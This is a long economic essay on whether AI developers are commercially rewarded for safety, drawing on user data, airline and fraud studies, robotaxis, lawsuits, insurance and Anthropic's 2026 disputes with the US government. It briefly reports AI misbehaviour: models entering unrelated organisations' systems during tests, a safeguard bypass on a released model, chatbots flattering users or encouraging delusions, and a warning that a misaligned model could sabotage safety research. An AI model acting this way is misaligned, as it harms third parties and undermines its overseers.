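Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 and 969 million a month from May to August (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). The share of new users still visiting six months later rose from 25 to 45 percent, but the data end in August, so that figure can't yet include people who joined in March.

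The number of American consumers paying for Claude also rose by about 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to card records in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 people who were paying for both services in December 2025. Six months later, 25 percent were paying only for Claude, 5 percent were paying only for ChatGPT, and about two thirds were still paying for both. These people had chosen Claude before the dispute, so they are a poor guide to those who joined because of it.

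In a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, 3.0 percent of American adults said in early March that they had used Claude in the past week, and 4.3 percent said so a month later. That is an increase of roughly 3.5 million people, although the sample included so few Claude users that chance could account for a good part of it. The first interviews took place after the weekend of the uninstalls, so the survey may also have missed the initial jump.

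These figures don't show why people came to Claude. The steepest rise in new paying subscribers ran from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, so much of it came before OpenAI's deal. The Free Press Journal also credits new products and Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT and promised Claude would never have any. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, warned that general interest in AI tools might have contributed to the jump in downloads, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

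### Safety or a political stand

Anthropic's refusal mainly protected people who were not its customers, so this is one of the few cases in which consumers seem to have rewarded a developer for protecting strangers. The conditional view predicts that they would not have done so. However, Americans who worry about mass surveillance may have been thinking of themselves, and the refusal was front-page news, unlike almost any other safeguard.

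Politics clearly played a part. Some people who left ChatGPT also objected to an OpenAI executive's donation to a group that supports President Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). QuitGPT had started in January, before the deal existed. A fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic deserved applause for standing up to the government. That is praise for the company's independence, and it would apply equally to a company with unsafe models.

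Users responded differently to other news about Anthropic's safety. When Anthropic weakened its safety policy that February, people still flocked to Claude. When the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, visits to Claude's website hardly changed. The Next Web suggested that this clash had helped Anthropic with consumers, but the card records it reported ended in May, before the shutdown.

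### What people say and what they do

In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Yet consumers keep adopting AI whatever they think of it. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) observed that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users while public opinion of AI was getting worse.

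The growth of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the same gap. In January 2026, Grok drew worldwide criticism for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and most of the victims were not the people choosing the app. Its share of daily chatbot users still reached more than 15 percent in February, up from 8 percent in September 2025, according to Apptopia. It slipped to 13.5 percent in March.

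It makes sense to want a law on AI safety and still use whichever chatbot works best. Someone who fears that AI will help terrorists gains almost nothing by switching chatbots, because the terrorists can go on using the old one. A law that covers every developer would protect that person. Surveys about rules are therefore a poor guide to what people will pay for. A choice experiment would be more informative, as it would for business buyers.

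### Which kinds of safety users can see

Users notice what happens in their own conversations, such as when a chatbot praises a silly idea, interrupts them with adverts or refuses a harmless request. They also hear about a company's stand when it makes the news. But they can't see whether a model would help someone else plan a cyberattack, or whether its developer's research on controlling stronger systems is any good.

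Even the protections users can see often look like faults to them. A refusal gets in the way, a reminder to take a break is a nuisance, and an honest answer may seem unfriendly. Reliability is different because a user who catches an invented fact knows at once that the product has failed.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that warnings about flattery could help users recognise it, though one of their own results gives reason for doubt. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told that the same reply came from a person, but flattery influenced both groups just as much.

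Safety may sell better when one person chooses the chatbot and another uses it. A parent may pay for limits that a teenager would switch off, because the parent doesn't experience the flattery that keeps the teenager chatting. OpenAI now lets parents receive an alert if their child's messages suggest a plan for self-harm.

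## Whether accidents cost the company that causes them

Preventing an accident saves a company money only if the accident would have cost it something. Airlines are a good test of whether it would, because crashes are widely reported and most of the victims are the airline's own customers. If the conditional view is right, passengers will switch from a careless airline to its competitors.

The commercial penalty for an airline accident is mild. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand for an airline's flights after an accident with the demand otherwise expected. Insurance pays most of the direct costs of a crash, but airlines can't insure against losing passengers, and some people had argued that this threat was enough to keep them careful. The paper found little or no loss of passengers before the US government deregulated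 the industry in 1978, and only weak signs of one after later crashes. The airline's shares fell by more than chance would explain, but by very little compared with the accident's cost to society.

Perhaps passengers learn little about an airline from a single crash. Suppose half of all airlines have two accidents per million flights and the other half have four. If an airline with 300,000 flights a year has one accident in a year, a passenger who knew nothing else should raise the probability that it belongs to the more dangerous half from 50 percent to only 52 percent, because about a third of the safer airlines of that size would also have exactly one accident that year. Passengers may also assume that regulators keep every airline reasonably safe.

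### Airlines that could afford to be safe

An airline's finances also affect its safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether profit in one year predicted accidents in the next. Using the earlier year's profit matters because an accident can itself reduce profit. She measured profit by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue.

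Airlines with higher margins had fewer accidents afterwards. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Chance alone would produce a link this strong about 7 percent of the time, so the main estimate is suggestive at best.

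But the link became stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This comparison removes lasting differences between airlines, so good management can't easily explain the result. The same kind of comparison had the opposite effect on Berchicci and King's estimates of whether responsibility raises profit.

The effect seemed concentrated among the smaller airlines in the sample, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with roughly 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, which Rose suggested might be because regulators watch them more closely or because they can borrow more easily in a bad year. Her data couldn't show why low profits led to accidents, but an airline short of cash may put off maintenance, and one close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a disaster.

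Accidents are rare, so Rose also looked at less serious incidents reported by 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. Among the smallest airlines, a one-point rise in margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports, but among the largest airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents. These figures are harder to interpret, because an airline that takes safety seriously may report more of its near misses.

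A later study by Madsen, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their goals. Trimming a few costs can bring an airline to its target only if it is slightly short, though Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to meet a profit goal. An AI developer that has promised investors a certain quarterly revenue may face a similar temptation when a safety test threatens to delay a release.

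### Deceiving investors and harming strangers

Other researchers have compared how much companies lose when they harm different kinds of people. They estimate the *reputational penalty*, which is a company's loss in value beyond its fines, damages and repair costs. If news of an offence lowers a company's value by $100 million and investors expect $30 million in fines and damages, the reputational penalty is $70 million.

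*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no reputational penalty for pollution. The study collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over the two days around the first press report, according to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an investment company. Share prices fell, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more.

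*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In newer cases, legal penalties were higher on average but share prices fell less. The reputational penalty was still indistinguishable from zero, even though the public presumably cared more about the environment by then.

Companies that deceive their investors lose far more. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38 percent of their market value when the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, the loss would divide up like this:

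| Source of the loss | Share of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investors correct for the false accounts | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Expected fines and lawsuits | 8.8% | $33 million |
| Reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |

The last row covers the sales the company is likely to lose and the worse terms it can expect from lenders and suppliers. These losses were more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Companies that depended heavily on promises no court would enforce lost the most. A business that hands its daily work to an AI agent relies on many such promises, for example that the developer will keep the agent reliable and disclose its faults.

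In estimates like this one, the reputational penalty is whatever loss remains after the researchers subtract everything else. News about an American fraud case can come out over several years, so the estimate may include losses from unrelated bad news in that time. The study also covers only companies that were caught, so it can't show whether fraud is profitable on average.

British enforcement cases provide a cleaner test. Until about 2011, regulators announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine, and investors hardly ever sued afterwards, so the market learned everything at once. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined 341 cases from this period and found that reputational losses were, on average, nearly nine times as large as the fines. The whole effect came from misconduct that harmed customers or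 investors. When a company harmed third parties, for example by failing to stop money laundering, its share price did not react.

Customers who learn that a bank has cheated other customers have reason to fear that it will cheat them too, so they leave or demand better terms. If the bank has laundered money for a drug gang, they may be disgusted, but the bank could still be treating them well. Similarly, when a paint company pollutes a river, the pollution doesn't make the paint its customers buy any worse.

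The American comparison doesn't prove that the victim's identity matters, because false accounts also suggest dishonesty, whereas a chemical leak may be bad luck. Deliberate deception probably changes people's opinion of a company more than an accident does, which may be why airlines lose so little after a crash even though their customers are among the dead. The British result is more convincing because the same regulators announced both kinds of misconduct in the same way. Armour and colleagues argued in VoxEU that penalties should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

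### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its business after harming someone who was not its customer. It completed up to 10,000 rides a week at its peak and planned to expand to more than a dozen cities in 2024, according to The Robot Report. On October 2, 2023, a driver in another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then struck her and dragged her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

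Cruise's handling of the accident made matters worse. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that a state commission accused Cruise of covering up details of the crash for more than two weeks, and that many of the company's leaders were forced out. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence federal investigators and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*. GM also paid the injured woman a substantial settlement.

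GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to Silicon Republic's *GM puts the brakes on its Cruise robotaxi project*. The criminal fine equaled less than five hours of those savings. The suspension did far more damage because it kept Cruise off the road while its competitors expanded.

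It is unclear how much the accident cost GM, because Cruise was already losing money. From 2016 onwards, it had more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue, according to Michigan Public (2024). GM might have closed it a year or two later anyway. If so, the chance of future profit that GM lost may not have been worth much. Regulators and then GM itself imposed the loss. Passengers had little say, since they could no longer book a ride in California.

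Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has done much better. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it served 14 cities by September 2026, and it now provides more than half a million rides a week. The company says that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warns that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so data from earlier miles may be a poor guide to how today's cars perform.

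Even so, regulators have twice interrupted Waymo's growth in 2026. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, as it had in May after similar incidents.

The first interruption gives a rough idea of how many rides a pause can lose. Waymo's California rides peaked at about 330,000 a week in April and averaged about 288,000 in July and August, when freeway trips were mostly unavailable. They then rose to a record 357,000 in September, according to state data analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If the pause explains the whole summer dip, Waymo lost about 13 percent of its rides in the state,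 but summer travel habits may explain part of it.

The collisions Waymo reported in California also fell, from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although it drove 18 percent more miles. The rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6. The counts include even the slightest contact.

Waymo was safer than Cruise, but that may not be why it succeeded, because it also had a richer and more patient owner that could pay for years of testing before expecting much revenue. Rose's findings on airlines suggest that this kind of funding improves safety. The comparison does show that a company that needs a permit to operate can suffer badly for endangering strangers, because the regulator can act on their behalf. Most AI developers, however, don't need a permit to release a chatbot.

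### Grok's sexual images

Governments acted quickly after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people in the winter of 2025–26. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X, Elon Musk's social network, to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned the abuse into a paid feature. xAI then tried to stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

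Customers and investors did not visibly punish xAI. Grok's share of daily chatbot users was higher in February than before the scandal. On January 6, as criticism was growing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. In February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

The funding is weak evidence that investors didn't care, because they had probably agreed to most of it before the scandal broke. The SpaceX price is even weaker evidence, because Musk controlled both companies. Grok might also have grown faster without the scandal. But the outcome fits the conditional view. The victims could see the harm and trace it to a particular product, but most weren't customers and couldn't stop buying from xAI, so whatever pressure it faced came from governments.

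### Lawsuits over harm to users

Chatbots can also harm their users, and families have sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product, and American law can hold a company responsible for harm caused by a product's defective design.

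In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell what the deaths cost them. Character.AI also gave up some business in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the app's main attraction.

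OpenAI faced its first wrongful-death suit in August 2025, from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that its chatbot caused his death. It announced parental controls within weeks of the suit. Seven more suits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions that the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had encouraged.

These cases can penalize developers for harm that market pressure misses. A user who is becoming deluded often likes the chatbot that is doing the damage, so the developer may see no drop in visits, and a user who has died can't complain. A lawsuit lets someone else respond, but a family must still find the conversations and persuade a court that they caused the harm, which will be much harder if the user only became lonelier or lost a job.

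Even rare lawsuits could become expensive. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 560,000 or so ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania won $10 million. The 56 awards would cost $560 million, enough to pay for a great deal of safety testing. If each award were $500,000, the total would be only $28 million, and a company might treat it as an ordinary cost of business. The size of the awards will therefore matter as much as whether plaintiffs win.

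### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic described four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. OpenAI, Google and Meta also acknowledged incidents involving their models.

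The models entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests, and there is no clear sign that the developers lost customers as a result. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but nobody has separated the effect of the incidents from the many other possible causes.

Investors weren't put off either. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before. The company also warned that AI systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. Less than a month after publishing the filing, Anthropic went public, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion on the first day. They might have paid even more without the incidents, but Anthropic had no share price in July, so there is no way to measure a fall.

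Google's and Meta's shares were trading at the time, but both companies are too large for the effect of one incident to show in the share price. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, ordinary daily noise is about $45 billion, which would hide even a $5 billion loss.

Regulators may impose a cost even though customers did not. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts testing done for research. If the Commission found a violation, it could fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, or roughly 0.06 percent of the company's value on its first day of trading. An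 order to change how a company tests or sells its models could cost it more than the fine.

Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason to prevent its models from misbehaving when it uses them internally. Nolan notes that Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. The prospectus warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic would bear much of this harm itself, so it should want to prevent it even if no customer or regulator found out.

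### Who pays when a company is insured

Insurance also changes what an accident costs the company that causes it, because it moves the loss to the insurer. Whether this makes companies more or less careful depends on how insurers set premiums.

Suppose an AI company has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a $200 million claim. Its expected loss is $4 million a year, and an insurer might charge that amount plus a margin. Better safeguards would cost $1 million a year and halve the risk. If the insurer can tell that the company has become safer, it can cut the premium by $2 million, twice what the safeguards cost. If the insurer can't tell, like Akerlof's used-car buyer who can't distinguish good cars from bad ones, the premium stays the same and the company loses the $1 million it spent on safeguards.

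Some insurers are trying to judge AI companies more precisely. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, checks AI agents against its own safety standard, certifies those that pass, and arranges insurance for them. Businesses buying agents could also treat the certificate as evidence of quality. However, the startup earns money from both the standard and the insurance, and the certificate is only useful if careless developers fail the checks.

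Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Insurers have little past data from which to price such claims. The harm is also harder to insure than fire damage because a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, while fires rarely affect so many policyholders at once.

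An exclusion can make a company more careful. Without insurance, the company in the example would bear the whole $4 million expected loss, so the $1 million safeguards would be worth buying. This works only if the company could pay a $200 million claim. A small business that builds a product on someone else's model might go bankrupt instead, leaving the victims with little.

Even a well-informed insurer would give a developer almost no incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the policy would cap what the insurer pays. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a developer cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. Expected harm to society falls by $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment falls by only $1 million, so that is the most it could fairly take off the premium. If the safety work cost $100 million, the developer would need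 another reason to do it. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which suggests that no insurer will offer a limit high enough to close that gap.

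## How governments and investors have treated caution

People who think safety is profitable expect a careful developer to earn goodwill from governments and patience from investors. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic twice, first for limiting the military's use of Claude and then because someone had bypassed the safeguards on a new model. But investors bid up Anthropic's shares on the day it announced a delay for safety reasons.

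### Two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the military asked Claude to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work while these terms were in force, so it did not at first treat the limits as a security risk.

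In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The argument about weapons concerns the quality of the product, which a buyer might be expected to care about, but the Pentagon wanted to judge that for itself. The argument about surveillance concerns protecting people who have no part in the contract.

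Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

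### From a lost contract to a blacklist

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

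The law Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, shut it out of contracts for such systems. Hegseth's announcement had gone much further and would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military and sell Claude, to give up one business or the other. They kept selling Claude, which spared Anthropic what could have been its largest loss.

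Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI during a war.

On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had by then dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly reach into models the military was using, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That left the government's distrust of a company that had criticised the Pentagon in the press, and the judge held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated its right to free speech. The court also noted that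 on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official had told Amodei they were "very close" to an agreement. But it said the Pentagon could choose any supplier, so the ruling could not win Anthropic its contract back.

On September 25, the Washington court reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold the label under the other law and finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. At a hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had raised concerns that would apply to any developer's model. Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

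On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's objection was operational as well as political. One of its officials said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request an exception to the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations less predictable. Even a customer that cared a great deal about safety might refuse to depend on such a supplier.

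If the California court was right about the motive, Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it refused more quietly. The publicity that helped bring users over from ChatGPT also helped provoke the government. This is a problem for the idea of a race to the top, which requires a careful developer to make its caution visible.

### The losses beside the revenue

In March Anthropic gave the Washington court evidence that cancelled contracts could cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The California ruling said the government's measures threatened to cripple Anthropic.

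The two-year, $200 million military contract was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of Anthropic's $4.8 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue rose to about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the blacklisting, and to $17 billion in the third. The company had expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

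Fast growth can hide a large loss. If the blacklisting cost Anthropic $1 billion of sales in the second quarter, the company would otherwise have taken in $12.5 billion, and nobody could tell from the accounts. Anthropic was also short of chips, so other customers could replace the contractors who left, and the company may have lost less than the cancelled contracts were worth. The same dispute would have done much more damage to a developer with spare chips and revenue of $100 million a quarter, since a loss of $25 million would be a quarter of its sales.

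Some of the damage may come later. Nolan reported that the prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits end, and said customers might demand extra contractual protections. For example, a bank that builds its software around Claude may want the right to end its contract without penalty if the government bans its supplier again.

The government never stopped wanting Anthropic's best models. In April, before letting outsiders use Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's capabilities, and Amodei had friendly talks at the White House ten days after the public announcement. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around that time, while the administration was still defending the blacklist in court. Warning officials early was a safety measure and may have helped repair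 relations, but officials would have had little reason to talk to a careful company with a mediocre model.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The second clash was over the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within a week of Fable's release. The order, based on export controls, barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models. According to a company statement quoted by Thompson, the government gave no details of its security concern.

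On its face, the order punished Anthropic for too little caution. The company had released a model with safeguards that someone could bypass, and so it lost the use of it. If governments did this to every developer whose safeguards failed, stronger safeguards would be an excellent investment.

Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other companies' public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, the order applied to a developer with imperfect safeguards but not to developers that had none against this use. Anthropic had also spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, which may have made officials quicker to treat a minor bypass as an emergency. A rival could conclude that it is safer to say less about what its models can do.

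Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor. White House officials suggested that its leaders were being careless about a real threat. Amazon apparently reported the bypass, and it had little reason to invent a problem because it invests in Anthropic and sells its models.

In February the government objected to limits on its own use of Claude, and in June it demanded tighter limits on foreigners' use of Fable. The two disputes don't show that it was for or against caution in general. Like the customers in the conditional view, the government valued safeguards that protected it and resisted those that protected other people from it.

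The shutdown doesn't seem to have done lasting commercial damage. Anthropic was selling Fable again by the start of September, and it beat its revenue forecast for the quarter in which the order came. But Fable had been on sale for only a few days, so it would have added little to that quarter's revenue anyway. The order probably did more harm by delaying sales for weeks and by taking up the time of senior staff, who went to Washington to try to get it lifted.

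### The price of delay

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety precautions could slow it down relative to its rivals. It also disclosed that models released in the previous six months had brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. That share was at least $13.6 billion, or just over $1 billion a week.

A six-week delay would cost less than six times that amount. Few businesses change supplier in a given year, so most customers who buy the newest Claude model would probably buy the previous one if the newest didn't exist. Anthropic would lose the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, plus any customers who left for a rival during the delay.

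In an invented example, a developer sells $1.3 billion of AI a week, close to Anthropic's average in the third quarter. A new model would raise its sales by 20 percent, or $260 million a week, and the developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving customers. It releases the model six weeks late.

| What customers do | Lost revenue | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| They keep using the old model until the new one arrives | $1.56 billion | $0.62 billion |
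| They also move 5 percent of existing sales to a rival for 26 weeks | $3.25 billion | $1.30 billion |

If a serious accident would cost the company $100 billion, the delay would pay for itself if it cut the chance of that accident by about 0.6 percentage points in the first case, or 1.3 in the second. The company would need a bigger reduction if every later model also slipped by six weeks, because it would lose sales each time, and a smaller one if it could use the idle chips to serve customers.

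The nearest real case is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos, when the company was worth about $380 billion and preparing to sell shares. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called this stance unusual but thought it might pay off in the long run. Anthropic released Fable nine weeks later. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, so a company with other popular models to sell could clearly withstand a nine-week wait. Nobody knows how much faster revenue would have grown with Mythos on general sale, or whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer it widely.

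Friedman expected shareholders to dismiss an executive who spent their money on other people's safety. Anthropic's shareholders can't easily do that, because the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally appoints a majority of the board. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, so the share price is the main evidence of what they think.

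### The delay of November 2026

On Monday, November 30, Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment.

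Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

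Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45 after it delayed training its latest AI model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). This suggests that investors did not expect Anthropic to lose much of its lead because of the delay.

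An event study would first subtract the part of the share price move that the market explains. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent that day. The abnormal return was about 14.4 percent if Anthropic's shares normally moved in step with the index, and about 11.5 percent if they normally moved three times as much. Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days, and the five daily returns between its first day of trading and the announcement are too few to tell which estimate is closer.

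So few days can't show how much the shares usually jump about, either. If the typical daily abnormal move (the standard deviation) were 5 percent, a move of 14.4 percent or more, up or down, would happen by chance on roughly one day in 250. If it were 10 percent, it would happen about one day in seven. The previous trading day suggests that large moves were common:

| | Friday, November 27 | Monday, November 30 |
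|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.98% | +15.86% |
| Nasdaq | +2.31% | +1.45% |
| Difference | 8.7 points | 14.4 points |

Friday's figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Anthropic had not announced any delay by then. The shares had closed at about $82.79 on Wednesday, just below their initial offering price of $83. Nearly two fifths of the two-day rise came before Amodei's essay. 정 thought bargain-hunting investors also partly caused Monday's rise.

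### Other news on the same day

The most serious rival explanation is that investors were reacting to cryptography results Anthropic published on the same Monday. One of its models had found the results, which concerned encryption designed to resist quantum computers and included a new method of attack. The news also lifted shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, by 11.9 and 10.1 percent. Investors may have bought Anthropic because the results showed that it had an extraordinarily capable model that nobody else could sell.

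The timing doesn't show which of the two pieces of news raised the share price. The shares opened about 7 percent higher, soon after the essay appeared, and gained roughly another 8 percent during the day. But rumours of an encryption breakthrough had circulated all weekend while the market was closed, so Monday's opening price was the first that could reflect either the rumours or the delay.

Other AI stocks also rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4 percent and an index of chipmakers up 2.7 percent, after a month in which worries about the profitability of AI had pulled the market down. Alphabet competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, so it could gain from either Anthropic's delay or its success. Comparing Anthropic with Alphabet instead of the Nasdaq would cut the unexplained rise from 14.4 to about 8.5 percent, but some of the same news probably also contributed to Alphabet's rise.

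In the essay, Amodei went beyond a delay and called for laws that would require testing of every frontier model and block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. Investors who thought such limits had become more likely might expect all the developers to spend less on racing each other. They would then be welcoming a slower industry rather than one company's decision to slow down alone.

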